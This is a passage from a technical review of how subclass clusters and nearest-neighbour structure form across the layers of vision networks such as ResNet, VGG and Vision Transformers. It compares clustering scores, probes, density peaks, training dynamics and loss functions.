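| 153 | 0.83 | 0.6 |

At layer 148, half of an image's nearest neighbours belong to its class, against about one in 300 by chance, yet the clusters barely match the classes. Probe accuracy rises almost linearly through the network and peaks only at the end. These classes were labelled during training, so the figures don't measure how fast hidden subclasses would separate. Still, they show that Touvron and colleagues' coarse-label networks could have good nearest-neighbour scores and only weak clusters.

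### ResNet-50 and VGG-16 peak in different places

In ResNet-50, subclass AMI tends to increase throughout the network and is highest at the end. In VGG-16, it is highest at the first of the three fully connected layers. The penultimate layer is the second of these, so clustering only the penultimate embeddings underestimates how well VGG-16 separates subclasses. Nguyen and Kornblith found both patterns on entity-13, entity-13-shuffled and nonliving-26.

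One possible reason for VGG-16's early peak is that the first fully connected layer is the first to combine all parts of the image, while the second is closer to the labels, which give the network no reason to keep subclasses apart. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* provides some support for this. In a VGG-19 trained on fine classes, it found that the agreement between the network's clusters and the 300 classes kept growing through the last three fully connected layers, to an ARI of 0.33. These layers therefore improved the clusters when the classes had labels, whereas VGG-16's hidden subclasses were less distinct after the first fully connected layer.

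Closeness to the labels cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50's last block is just as close to the classifier and gives that network's best clusters, at least with the usual loss. (With a squared-error loss, AMI drops in the last few layers.)

The two architectures differ in other ways. ResNet-50 has shortcut connections, which VGG-16 lacks. It also has batch normalisation, a step that puts each number in the embedding on a common scale. If hᵢ is the i-th number for one image, batch normalisation replaces it with

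(hᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ,

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over a batch of images. A learned scale and shift usually follow. Layer normalisation uses the same formula, but takes the mean and standard deviation over all the numbers for a single image.

Nguyen and Kornblith separately added batch normalisation and layer normalisation to VGG-16 after every convolutional and fully connected layer. Both raised AMI only in the middle layers, and by more for shuffled superclasses than for natural ones. Batch normalisation helped more than layer normalisation. It also moved the AMI peak to an earlier layer, without making it higher or lower.

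Nguyen and Kornblith call the effect of normalisation "somewhat perplexing" and know of no work that explains it. One possible reason why layer normalisation might help less is the way it rescales the numbers. Batch normalisation rescales each number separately, so a number that varies a great deal between images no longer dominates the distances. Layer normalisation divides all the numbers for an image by the same amount, but Nguyen and Kornblith scaled every embedding to length 1 before clustering, which cancels that division. This explains only the direct effect on distances. Normalisation also changes what the network learns, which could matter more.

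Adding batch normalisation to VGG-16 moved the peak away from the output, so batch normalisation cannot alone explain ResNet-50's late peak. Shortcut connections are an obvious candidate, but Nguyen and Kornblith did not try adding them to VGG-16.

### Do Vision Transformers form weaker clusters?

Nguyen and Kornblith also trained a Vision Transformer, ViT-B/32, and recorded embeddings after the self-attention step and after the feedforward step of each block. Its highest AMI was lower than ResNet-50's. They conclude that Vision Transformers are less clusterable than "similarly performing ResNets", but the accuracies in their appendix show that the two networks did not perform similarly:

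| Network | Superclass accuracy, entity-13 | Superclass accuracy, entity-13-shuffled | Highest subclass AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% | At the end of the network |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% | At the first fully connected layer |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 86.6% | 78.1% | Same as plain VGG-16, but at an earlier layer |
| VGG-16 with layer normalisation | 77.2% | 73.6% | No higher than plain VGG-16 |
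| ViT-B/32 | 81.3% | 72.6% | Lower than ResNet-50; lower than VGG-16 on shuffled superclasses |

The Vision Transformer was 10.9 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50 on natural superclasses and 15.7 points less accurate on shuffled ones. Its weaker clusters could therefore come from the architecture or from having learned the task less well. A Vision Transformer has to learn some of what is built into a convolutional network from data, and the modified entity-13 has only about 67,600 training images.

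VGG-16 is a closer match to the Vision Transformer in accuracy, with leads of 5.0 and 3.9 points. Nguyen and Kornblith report that the Vision Transformer had a lower maximum AMI than VGG-16 only for shuffled superclasses, so it apparently did no worse on natural superclasses despite its lower accuracy.

Shuffling the superclasses lowered accuracy but raised AMI, so accuracy alone does not determine clusterability. However, shuffling also changes the task, so this result doesn't show how lower accuracy affects clustering on the same task. A fairer test would stop training ResNet-50 at about 81% accuracy on entity-13 and compare its clusters with the Vision Transformer's.

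Results from networks trained on fine labels also give reason to doubt that the architecture is the cause. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, clusters at the output of a Vision Transformer matched the 300 ImageNet classes with an ARI of about 0.55, the same as for a standard pretrained ResNet-152. The transformer's clusters began to form around the middle of the network, whereas in the convolutional networks most of the change happened in a few layers near the output. A transformer can evidently cluster classes well when it has labels for them, but whether it separates hidden subclasses as well as an equally accurate ResNet remains untested.

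### How the profiles change during training

Nguyen and Kornblith tracked AMI in the layers of VGG-16 over 400 passes through the training images. On the natural superclasses of all three datasets, AMI in most layers fluctuated throughout training. On entity-13-shuffled, AMI changed much after the first quarter of training only in the fully connected layers.

The difference may reflect how strongly the task constrains the embeddings. If a network recognises birds and armchairs by separate features, those features help predict the shared label, so training tends to keep them. Within a natural superclass, training can change features that distinguish one bird from another with little effect on the loss. AMI is also low for natural superclasses, so moving a few images between clusters changes it by a larger proportion.

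These fluctuations make it risky to rank layers using one saved copy of a network trained on natural superclasses. A small difference between neighbouring layers could reverse after a few more training passes. The early peak in VGG-16 is more reliable because it appears across datasets and in averages over three runs.

When the classes have labels, nearest neighbours improve faster than clusters. In a ResNet-152 trained for 90 passes through the data, the share of an image's nearest neighbours that came from its own class grew mostly in the first 13 passes. The match between clusters and classes, measured by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), grew steadily throughout, to about 0.45. Stopping training early would therefore lose more of the cluster structure than of the neighbourhood structure.

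However, longer training does not improve the clusters at every layer. In the networks Weng and colleagues trained without labels, clusters at the main network's output improved throughout training, but clusters at the projector's output got much worse late in training. The loss acts directly on the projector's output, so the layer closest to the training objective again had weaker clusters than an earlier one.

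### What early and late clusters contain

To show how the clusters change with depth, Nguyen and Kornblith took two superclasses from nonliving-26, "boat" and "ball", and divided each into four clusters at the first block of all four ResNet-50 stages. They show sample photographs from every cluster, labelled by true subclass, but do not describe what the photographs have in common or give a score for either superclass. Early layers respond mainly to edges and colours, so an early cluster of boats might share the colour of the water more than the type of boat. We can't tell from the samples alone how common such groupings are.

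In *DualToken*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) used SigLIP, a Vision Transformer trained to match images with captions, to group the ImageNet validation images into 1,000 clusters with k-means. At an early layer (layer 6), one cluster contained grid-like textures, including window screens and the mesh on monitors. Another contained scaly textures, and others contained images dominated by a single colour, such as red or blue. At a late layer (layer 26), the clusters mostly grouped images by meaning.

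A window screen and a monitor mesh look alike in close-up but belong to different classes, so a cluster containing both would score poorly against class labels even though its images are similar. An early layer with a low AMI may therefore still group images, but by something other than subclass. Song and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and did not measure how many followed colour or texture. SigLIP's captions also supply far more detail than superclass labels do.

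### Clustering in newer models

Recent studies have compared layers in models newer than Nguyen and Kornblith's, whose architectures are several years old. However, the newer models were trained differently, and the studies usually used classes from a whole dataset, not subclasses within one superclass. In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested every layer of seven video models on UCF101, a collection of clips of 101 human actions. They averaged the numbers within each layer to get one embedding per clip, ran a version of k-means, and separately fitted linear probes with eight labelled clips per class.

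The clusters were scored by V-measure, which is high only if each cluster contains mostly one class and each class falls mostly in one cluster. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is not corrected for chance.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for clustering | V-measure, best / last layer | Best layer for probe | Probe accuracy, best / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 24 | 23 | 0.771 / 0.770 | 23 | 81.3% / 80.7% |
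| PE-AV Small | 4 | 1 | 0.828 / 0.759 | 1 | 93.4% / 92.5% |
| PE-AV Large | 4 | 1 | 0.908 / 0.881 | 1 | 92.8% / 89.6% |
| X-CLIP | 12 | 10 | 0.805 / 0.796 | 12 | 83.6% / 83.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 42 | 13 | 0.767 / 0.598 | 14 | 80.2% / 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28 | 28 | 0.926 / 0.926 | 28 | 94.1% / 94.1% |
| LCO | 36 | 35 | 0.914 / 0.908 | 34 | 92.7% / 92.4% |

Six of the seven models cluster best before the last layer, but for three of them the gain is less than 0.01. Choosing the highest of many scores also slightly favours intermediate layers, since any of them might score highest by chance. Chance cannot explain the result for Gemma 4, whose clusters score 0.168 higher at layer 13 than at layer 42, with a standard deviation of only about 0.002 over ten repetitions at layer 13.

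Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues suggest that the best depth depends on what each model was trained to produce. Gemma 4 generates text, so its last layers have to predict the next word. Qwen3-VL and LCO were trained to produce embeddings, and their best layers are at or near the end. The models also differ in size, data and architecture, so the comparison cannot show that the training objective causes the difference.

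After its last layer, PE-AV Small applies further steps to produce its standard output. Those steps raised V-measure from 0.759 to 0.851, higher than at any layer, but lowered probe accuracy from 92.5% to 87.6%. A researcher using only probes would have chosen the first layer and missed the output's better clusters.

*HOLE* (2025) found that in a Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, the ten CIFAR-10 classes stay scattered over many clusters until the late layers. It used a measure called homogeneity, which is low when a class is scattered this way. Homogeneity stayed near its minimum of about 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then reached 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11, as the number of clusters fell from 199 to 33. Purity was high at every layer because even tiny clusters tend to contain only one class, so purity alone would not have revealed this change.

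The same work compares the network with a compressed copy that stores its numbers in 8 bits. Compression left the classes more scattered, lowering homogeneity by an average of 0.10 at layer 10 and 0.05 at layer 11 over three runs, but it hardly changed classification accuracy.

### Probes in newer models

Most recent work on intermediate layers evaluates them with probes or by performance on other tasks, and the findings conflict. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a model trained on images and captions has its best general-purpose embeddings in its intermediate layers. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without labels, classification improved smoothly from earlier to later layers. Estimating depth in a scene, tracking objects and matching points between views worked best around layer 32, though the last layer was only slightly worse.

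In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to differences between the training and test images. They probed a Vision Transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, using 11 datasets that included flowers, pets, sketches and deliberately corrupted photographs. The last layers did worse as the images became less like the training data. When they trained the network further on each dataset before probing it, the last layers did best.

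However, the further training used the same class labels that the probes then had to predict, so it made both the images and the labels familiar to the network. Hidden subclasses fall in between, because the network has trained on such images but never on the subclass labels. Nguyen and Kornblith probed for hidden subclasses, and accuracy still rose almost steadily towards the end of ResNet-50. So unfamiliar labels alone do not seem to lower probe accuracy in the last layers.

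*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 15 image models on 18 datasets. It also looked inside each transformer block, where a feedforward step expands the embedding, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result. Probing the expanded embedding just after the non-linear function worked best in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset.

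The researchers compared a probe's accuracy at the best place in the network with its accuracy at the last block's output. Moving to the best layer, but still using block outputs, gave about 32% of the gain on average. Staying at the last layer and using the expanded embedding gave about 42%. The probe's position within a block therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of layer. The researchers identified the best layer from test accuracy, so these figures are upper limits for anyone choosing it in advance.

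The gains over the last block's output were larger on harder datasets. For a medium-sized DINOv2 model, the best place improved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings. Earlier layers and other parts of a block were not always better for fine distinctions. With a DINOv3 model of the same size, no other place beat the last block's output for pet breeds, while the best place for aircraft types improved accuracy by 4.1 points.

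It is unclear whether the expanded embeddings would also give better subclass clusters, because Nguyen and Kornblith clustered only the embeddings after each residual connection in their Vision Transformer. The expanded embeddings have more dimensions than the block's output, and irrelevant dimensions could make the clusters worse, since Ward linkage and k-means cannot learn to ignore them as a probe can.

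Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, combine several layers instead of looking for a single best one. Their method starts with a layer from which a simple linear model can predict the labels well, then adds layers that help explain the remaining errors without repeating information from the layers already chosen. It also favours layers whose embeddings vary fairly evenly in all directions. The combinations outperformed standard choices across many models, and the gains were larger in deeper models. The method needs labels for the categories of interest, so it cannot find unlabelled subclasses.

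### Choosing a layer without subclass labels

A researcher searching for unknown subclasses cannot calculate AMI or fit a subclass probe at each layer. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested several measures that need only the embeddings. The best was RankMe, which estimates how many directions the embeddings use. If σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the table of embeddings, a measure of its extent in one direction, then

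RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼ σⱼ.

RankMe is 20 if the embeddings extend equally in 20 directions and in no others, and close to 1 if nearly all their extent is in one direction.

Across 21 comparisons (seven models on two probe tasks and one clustering task), the layer with the highest RankMe scored an average of 0.014 below the best layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last layer scored an average of 0.025 below the best. The layer chosen by RankMe did better than the last layer in eight comparisons, worse in four and equally well in nine. Its largest shortfall from the best layer was 0.056, compared with 0.169 for the last layer.

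RankMe may be less useful for finding hidden subclasses. A high value means the images differ in many ways, but they could differ in breed, pose, lighting or background. Only a third of the comparisons involved clustering, and none involved subclasses within a superclass. For networks trained on superclass labels, the direct evidence favours the last block of a ResNet-50 and the first fully connected layer of a plain VGG-16.

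## Do broad groups appear before fine ones as depth increases?

A network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is given labels for the fine classes but not for the broad groups. Beagles, poodles and minivans each have their own label, but no label marks beagles and poodles as dogs. The broad groups may form at an earlier layer than the fine classes.

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for such groups in a pretrained ResNet-152. They recorded its embeddings of 90,000 training images, 300 from each of 300 randomly chosen classes. They used two WordNet categories, animals and artifacts (objects made by people), as the broad groups because about 95% of the images in the 1,000-class ImageNet belong to one of them.

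### Neighbourhood overlap and density peaks

Neighbourhood overlap compares an image's k nearest neighbours at two layers:

χ = average over images of (number of neighbours common to both layers)/k.

Doimo and colleagues set k, the number of nearest neighbours, to 30. If 12 of an image's 30 neighbours at one layer are also among its 30 at another, its overlap between those layers is 0.4. To compare a layer with the labels, they counted how many of an image's neighbours shared its class.

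They also divided the images into density peaks, in five steps.

1. Estimate how densely images are packed around each image, using ρ = k/(N ω rᵈ). Here N is the number of images, r is the distance to the 30th nearest neighbour, and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The exponent d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the embeddings vary locally. It is typically between 10 and 100, even at layers whose embeddings contain about 100,000 numbers.
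2. Mark an image as a peak if it has a higher density than all of its 30 nearest neighbours and is not among the 30 nearest neighbours of any denser image.
3. Put every other image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbour of higher density. Following these links uphill always leads to a peak.
4. Find the saddle point between adjacent clusters, which is the densest image on their shared border. It resembles the pass between two mountains.
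5. Merge two clusters if log ρ(peak) − log ρ(saddle) < 2Z√((4k + 2)/(k(k + 1))), where Z sets the level of confidence. Repeat until every remaining peak passes the test.

Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives Z as 1.6. With k = 30, a peak must be at least about 3.2 times as dense as the saddle point to survive. A peak with a density of 100 would survive beside a saddle point of 25, but not beside one of 50.

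The method doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and it returns a single cluster if no sparse region divides the images. However, the number of peaks depends on how the researcher estimates density. When Doimo let the neighbourhood size vary from image to image, the input layer had 49 peaks instead of four, although most contained only a few images.

### Animals and artifacts separate before the classes

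| Layer of ResNet-152 | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large peaks, roughly light and dark photographs |
| 34 | One peak |
| 97 | Two large peaks, one mostly animals and one mostly artifacts |
| 142 | The same two peaks, holding 97% of the images |
| 145 | Smaller peaks for groups such as cars, spiders and thick-coated dogs |
| 148 | Peaks for birds, insects, ships and buildings, and for some single classes, such as iPods |
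| 152 | About one peak per class |

The division into light and dark photographs does not help classification, and it had disappeared by layer 34. At that layer, a few very simple images, such as dots or blobs on plain backgrounds, were near almost all the others. One of them was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Such hubs are common when the intrinsic dimension is high, and they make nearest neighbours in the middle layers a poor guide to what an image shows.

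From layer 10 to layer 142, the neighbourhoods changed slowly. Successive layers shared about 95% of neighbours, and replacing half of an image's neighbours took 20 to 30 layers. Just after layer 142, successive layers shared only 55%. Over the next nine layers or so, the share of neighbours from an image's own class rose from 10% to 72%. The ARI between the peaks and the 300 classes rose from 0 at layer 142 to 0.55 at the output. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, the sudden appearance of ordered clusters in a liquid starting to freeze.

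The broad groups formed first, but they were far from pure. The ARI between the peaks and the division into animals and artifacts never exceeded 0.22. If the two large peaks were equal in size and equally pure, an ARI of 0.22 would mean about 73% of images were in the right peak, compared with 50% by chance.

The same score fell to 0 when the large peaks broke up, but the network had not lost the distinction between animals and artifacts. At the output, the animal peaks and the artifact peaks still lay mostly on opposite sides of the researchers' plot. ARI penalises clusters that are finer than the grouping they are compared with, so even 300 perfect class clusters would score less than 0.01 against a two-way division.

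In Doimo's thesis, the late rise in the share of neighbours from the same class tended to be steeper and closer to the output in deeper convolutional networks. Clusters formed earlier and more gradually in the 24-block Vision Transformer. After block 7, two clusters of about 7,000 and 11,000 images had split off. Animals made up 80% of one and 90% of the other. Many other animals were still mixed with objects in a single cluster of 40,000 images.

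### A family tree at the output

Doimo and colleagues also used the saddle points at the output layer to arrange the animal peaks in a tree. A dense saddle point means the images form an almost continuous ridge between two peaks, so the algorithm joins the pair with the densest saddle point first. It then treats the pair as one group, averages the log densities of the saddle points between the pair and each remaining peak, and repeats.

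The first division in the tree separated mammals from other animals. Further down, the tree had branches for dogs, birds, reptiles and insects, and similar dog breeds were close together. The training labels contained none of these relationships. Complete neural collapse would have removed them, because it spaces classes evenly.

The researchers compared the tree with biological classification by eye. Related animals usually look alike, so the tree could reflect appearance more than ancestry. The positions of killer whales and great white sharks, both ImageNet classes, would help distinguish the two explanations, because these animals have similar shapes but are distantly related.

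### Why is the change sharp here but gradual under superclass training?

In the ResNet-50 networks that Nguyen and Kornblith trained on superclasses, subclass AMI rose unevenly with depth but had no comparable late jump. Their study used different labels, different images and a different clustering method.

The clustering method alone can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose two equally large groups of images are normally distributed along a line with the same standard deviation, and their centres move apart from one layer to the next. The table below compares an algorithm that must return two clusters with one that looks for density peaks and requires a peak to be 3.2 times as dense as the saddle point between peaks. The comparison ignores sampling noise.

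| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | ARI with two clusters requested | Peak density ÷ saddle density | ARI with density peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | Only one peak | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | Only one peak | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 3.7 | 0.91 |

As the groups move apart in equal steps, the first score rises throughout. The second score stays at 0 until the gap is deep enough, then jumps to 0.91. Ward linkage, which Nguyen and Kornblith used, always returns the requested number of clusters, so it can detect a weak tendency for subclasses to separate long before there is a gap between them.

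The same thing happens in real embeddings. As described in the previous section, linear probes on a ResNet-152 improve almost steadily with depth, while the peaks for individual classes appear only near the end. Doimo and colleagues found a similar contrast with centred kernel alignment, which compares two layers by the similarities between pairs of images. Each layer's similarity to the output rose steadily from the early layers when they counted all pairs, but rose sharply near the output when they counted only very close pairs.

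The difficulty of the task matters too. Doimo and colleagues also trained ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, and used the same method to measure the share of an image's neighbours that belong to its class. This share rose sharply only with ImageNet. With ordinary handwritten digits, 78% of an image's neighbours already shared its class in the raw pixels. The BREEDS datasets have only 13 to 26 superclasses, so networks trained on them might change more gradually even with the same measurement.

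Labels probably account for much of the remaining difference. A network trained with 1,000 labels has to separate the fine classes before the output, and Doimo's class scores measure that separation. A network trained with superclass labels doesn't have to separate them, so there is less reason to expect a sharp rise in fine-class grouping in its late layers.

Mehta and Bonner defined four broad classes from the main axes of variation in an AlexNet trained on 1,000 classes. When they plotted that network's embeddings of 50,000 images along the embeddings' two main directions, the four classes overlapped. In a similar network trained from scratch on the four labels, the classes occupied separate regions. A network trained on fine labels can therefore contain broad groups without arranging images mainly by those groups.

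The choice of images may matter least. Doimo and colleagues clustered training images, while Nguyen and Kornblith used new ones. A network can separate its training images more cleanly than new images, but the ResNet-152 that Doimo trained for the thesis had similar accuracy on both, about 77% on training images and 78.8% on test images. This suggests that the network had not simply memorised its training set, although random alterations to the training images may have lowered its accuracy on them.

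Neither research team tried both clustering methods on the same network. Density peaks would be hard to use on the BREEDS validation images, because each subclass has only 50 images and a neighbourhood of 30 would cover more than half of them. It would be easier to run Ward linkage on a sample of the ResNet-152 embeddings, first with two clusters and then with one per class. This would show how much of the jump depends on the method.

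### Nearest neighbours in newer networks

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) traced how an image's nearest neighbours changed across the layers of four large models. A Vision Transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt were classifiers, while DINOv2 and iGPT learned without class labels. For a photograph of a dog, the nearest neighbours in early layers mostly shared the photograph's green background. In the middle layers they were four-legged mammals, often in the same position as the dog. In the late layers of every model except iGPT they were dogs, often of the same breed.

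Broad groups again appear before fine ones, although the researchers show this for only four photographs. They also grouped 900 images by simple visual properties (edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness). In early layers, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of these groups with it, compared with about 15% of random neighbours. The share fell considerably in the late layers of both classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. As depth increased, neighbours shared more of the names that people gave them, except in iGPT, where this agreement was low throughout and highest in the middle layers.

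The Vision Transformer changed smoothly from layer to layer, as in Doimo's thesis. ConvNeXt's neighbourhoods changed a great deal between some adjacent layers and then partly changed back, rather than making one late jump. For one class, pizza, the accuracy of a linear probe moved repeatedly between 50% and 100%. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that different layers specialise in different classes. Individual curves like this one are weak evidence, because the test set probably contained only about five pictures of each class. But the other models were given the same test, and ConvNeXt's curves were rougher overall.

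### Broad categories also come first during training

Doimo looked only at the output and found that groups form during training in an order similar to the one across the layers of a finished network. After one pass through the training data, 90% of an image's nearest neighbours were on the correct side of the division between animals and objects. Clusters for individual classes took much longer to form. Before training, peaks of more than 10,000 images contained 67% of the data. By the 13th pass, no peaks were that large, and by the 55th, 75% of the images were in peaks of 20 to 500.

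In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) measured the order in which broad and fine groups appear in the network's predictions. They trained networks on all 1,000 classes and checked whether each prediction fell in the right broad group, even if the exact class was wrong. As a control, they made random groups of the same sizes. The table gives the number of passes through the data that a ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its highest accuracy.

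| Grouping | WordNet groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| All classes, 3 groups | 6 | 64 |
| All classes, 72 groups | 31 | 114 |
| Animals only, 2 groups | 6 | 46 |
| Animals only, 7 groups | 20 | 109 |
| Animals only, 18 groups | 48 | 114 |

The control is necessary because it is easier to guess one of three groups than one of 1,000 classes. If the network identifies the exact class with probability p, its expected accuracy on random groups is

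p + (1 − p) Σ q²,

where q is each group's share of the images. The second term is the chance that a wrong class happens to lie in the right group. For the three groups (522 classes of artifacts, 398 of animals and 80 of everything else), Σ q² is about 0.44. Accuracy on random groups therefore improves only as the network learns individual classes. It improves faster on the WordNet groups because early mistakes tend to be between related classes, such as two kinds of dog.

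The researchers found the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a Vision Transformer and MobileNet-V3, a small convolutional network. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-100, whose superclasses are small and sometimes hard to tell apart. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) reports a similar order on ImageNet using a different measure of similarity, based on how two images' losses vary together when the network's weights change slightly. In plots from successive stages of training, neighbourhoods were mixed at first, then followed the WordNet categories more and more closely.

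Malashin and colleagues also compared the distances between classes in the embedding with the number of steps between them in WordNet. In the late layers of ResNet-50, the correlation rose rapidly in the first five passes, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined.

They trained a ResNet-152 on unaltered images until it classified nearly all of them correctly, to see what happens as collapse sets in. In a plot of individual images from the end of training, related classes no longer lay near one another. But related classes were still close together when the researchers plotted the average embedding of each class, though less clearly than earlier in training. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual images, so it can reveal relationships that the first plot hides.

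### Broad groups still need the late layers

One possible explanation for this order is that early layers settle first during training and already contain enough information to recognise broad groups. Malashin and colleagues tested this by fitting linear probes at different depths. In a trained ResNet-18, probes fitted to the 1,000 classes put images in the right one of the three broad groups with these accuracies:

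| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% | 79.6% | 87.7% | 95.5% | 95.8% |

Always guessing "artifact" would score about 52%, so the early stages contain some information about the broad groups, but much less than the last stage. The pattern was similar for the 1,000 fine classes. No intermediate layer matched the top layers on the broad groups in any of the networks tested.

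In Doimo's thesis, a probe that separated animals from objects stopped improving around layer 124 of a ResNet-152. That probe was trained on 75,000 images, compared with about 10,000 for Malashin's. It also used images from the network's own training set and had only two groups to separate. These differences might explain the earlier plateau, but layer 124 is still about four-fifths of the way through the network.

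Malashin and colleagues tested another explanation, that a network learns the coarse shapes visible in a blurred photograph before it learns fine detail. They blurred the test images and compared networks from early and late in training. The early networks depended on fine detail at least as much as the late ones, even for recognising broad groups.

Their preferred explanation is that classes in the same broad group share features. Many more images contain fur than contain beagle markings, so training more often adjusts the neurons that detect fur.

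### Does visual similarity come first?

In ImageNet, broad groups appear before the narrower labelled classes. On Coarse CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite order, with the ten original classes appearing before the five mixed superclasses.

Both results make sense if networks first group images that look alike. Two dogs look more alike than a dog and an airplane, so the original classes appear before the mixed superclass. Two animals usually look more alike than an animal and a vehicle, so animals come together before the network separates the species. Malashin's random groups also fit this explanation, since the network learned them no faster than we would expect from their individual classes.

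The account is still partly an after-the-fact interpretation, because none of these studies measured visual similarity independently and used it to predict the order. WordNet's categories are an imperfect substitute because they are based on meaning. Features shared by all animals are a sign of visual similarity, but they are also more common than features of a single species, so "similar images first" and "common features first" predict the same order in ImageNet. An experiment could separate these explanations by making a broad group rarer without changing how much its members look alike.

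Coarse CIFAR-10 also allows a stricter test, because six of its ten original classes are animals and four are vehicles. If visual similarity determines the order at every level, cats and dogs should move closer together before the ten classes separate, even though they have different training labels. Yang and colleagues number the animals as classes 2 to 7, so an early heatmap of distances should then have a dark square in the middle, but they discuss only the diagonal lines.

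If similar images come together first, this would help explain why the clusters in natural superclasses are weak. A network trained on ImageNet's labels eventually has to separate beagles from poodles, but one trained with a single "dog" label never does.

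## How do the training objective and the pretraining labels change the clusters?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned by minimising softmax cross-entropy, the usual classification loss (−log p). Other losses train models to give the same correct answers but produce different arrangements of the embeddings, and many newer models train without class labels.

### Squared error weakens clusters in the last layers

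Nguyen and Kornblith compared softmax cross-entropy with squared error. In its simplest form, squared error is

L = Σ_c (s_c − y_c)²,

where s_c is the score for class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They trained a ResNet-50 on living-17 with each loss and clustered the images within each superclass. AMI was about the same through most of the network, but fell in the last few layers under squared error. On entity-13-shuffled, whose subclasses form much clearer clusters, the fall was steep.

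They suggest that the last layers may fit the training classes so closely that they lose other structure. This explanation draws on a 2021 study by Simon Kornblith and three co-authors, who found that squared error separates the training classes more strongly than cross-entropy does.

The two formulas could explain this. Suppose a network with 17 superclasses scores one dog 10 points higher for "dog" than for any other superclass, and another dog 15 points higher. Their cross-entropy losses are about 0.0007 and 0.000005, so cross-entropy training does very little to make the two dogs more alike. Squared error is zero only when every dog scores exactly 1 for "dog", and a score of 1.5 adds 0.25 to the loss, so training with squared error keeps pushing dogs towards the same scores.

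However, stronger class separation would not by itself lower AMI. If all the differences among dogs shrank equally, the clusters within the dog superclass would stay the same. Squared error must shrink the differences between subclasses more than other differences, such as those in pose. Nguyen and Kornblith did not test why, and the score formula still does not constrain most directions of a 2,048-number embedding.

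The learning rate may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues found that it affects how clearly subclasses separate. Nguyen and Kornblith used 0.1 for ResNets with cross-entropy but reduced it to 0.001 for squared error.

### Nine objectives and four outside datasets

A second experiment used networks that Kornblith and co-authors had already trained for the 2021 study, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with nine different losses and regularisation methods. Nguyen and Kornblith took the penultimate embeddings of four other datasets and checked whether the clusters matched those datasets' own classes:

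| Dataset | Classes | Overlap with ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| TF Flowers | 5 kinds of flower | Daisy only |
| UC Merced | 21 kinds of land use, seen from above | "Buildings" at most |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 breeds of cat and dog | 25 breeds |
| Cars196 | 196 combinations of make, model and year | General types only, such as "sports car" |

Unlike in the BREEDS test, the networks had not trained on these datasets, and the algorithm clustered each dataset as a whole, so separating cats from dogs counts towards the score on the pets dataset.

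Among the ImageNet networks, those trained with squared error gave the worst clusters across the four datasets. Those trained with cosine softmax, which scores each class by the angle between an embedding and that class's weights, gave the second worst. Squared error also did worse than cross-entropy on all four datasets when Nguyen and Kornblith used their own networks, trained on living-17 or entity-13-shuffled. Since the ImageNet networks came from a separate study, the learning rate in the BREEDS experiments probably doesn't fully explain squared error's poor results.

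Plain softmax cross-entropy was not the best choice either. Three alternatives could give better clusters, especially for pets:

- Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the class probabilities need not add up to 1.
- Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the embedding to zero during training, so the classifier cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.
- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower figure and spreads the remainder over the other classes.

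The 2021 study had ranked the same networks differently. Plain softmax did best when Kornblith and co-authors trained linear classifiers on the networks' frozen embeddings of other datasets, and also when they used nearest neighbours.

Linear classifiers can reweight directions, which might explain why a loss that shrinks weak directions would help clustering and hurt linear classifiers. But this cannot explain the nearest-neighbour result, because nearest neighbours, like clustering, use unweighted distances. Perhaps softmax places each breed's images near one another but leaves no clear gaps between breeds, as in the rectangle of beagles and poodles described earlier. Nguyen and Kornblith did not look for such gaps.

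### How much do finer pretraining labels help?

Nguyen and Kornblith also trained ResNet-50s on the BREEDS datasets with either superclass or subclass labels, then clustered the same four outside datasets. Subclass labels generally gave slightly higher purity.

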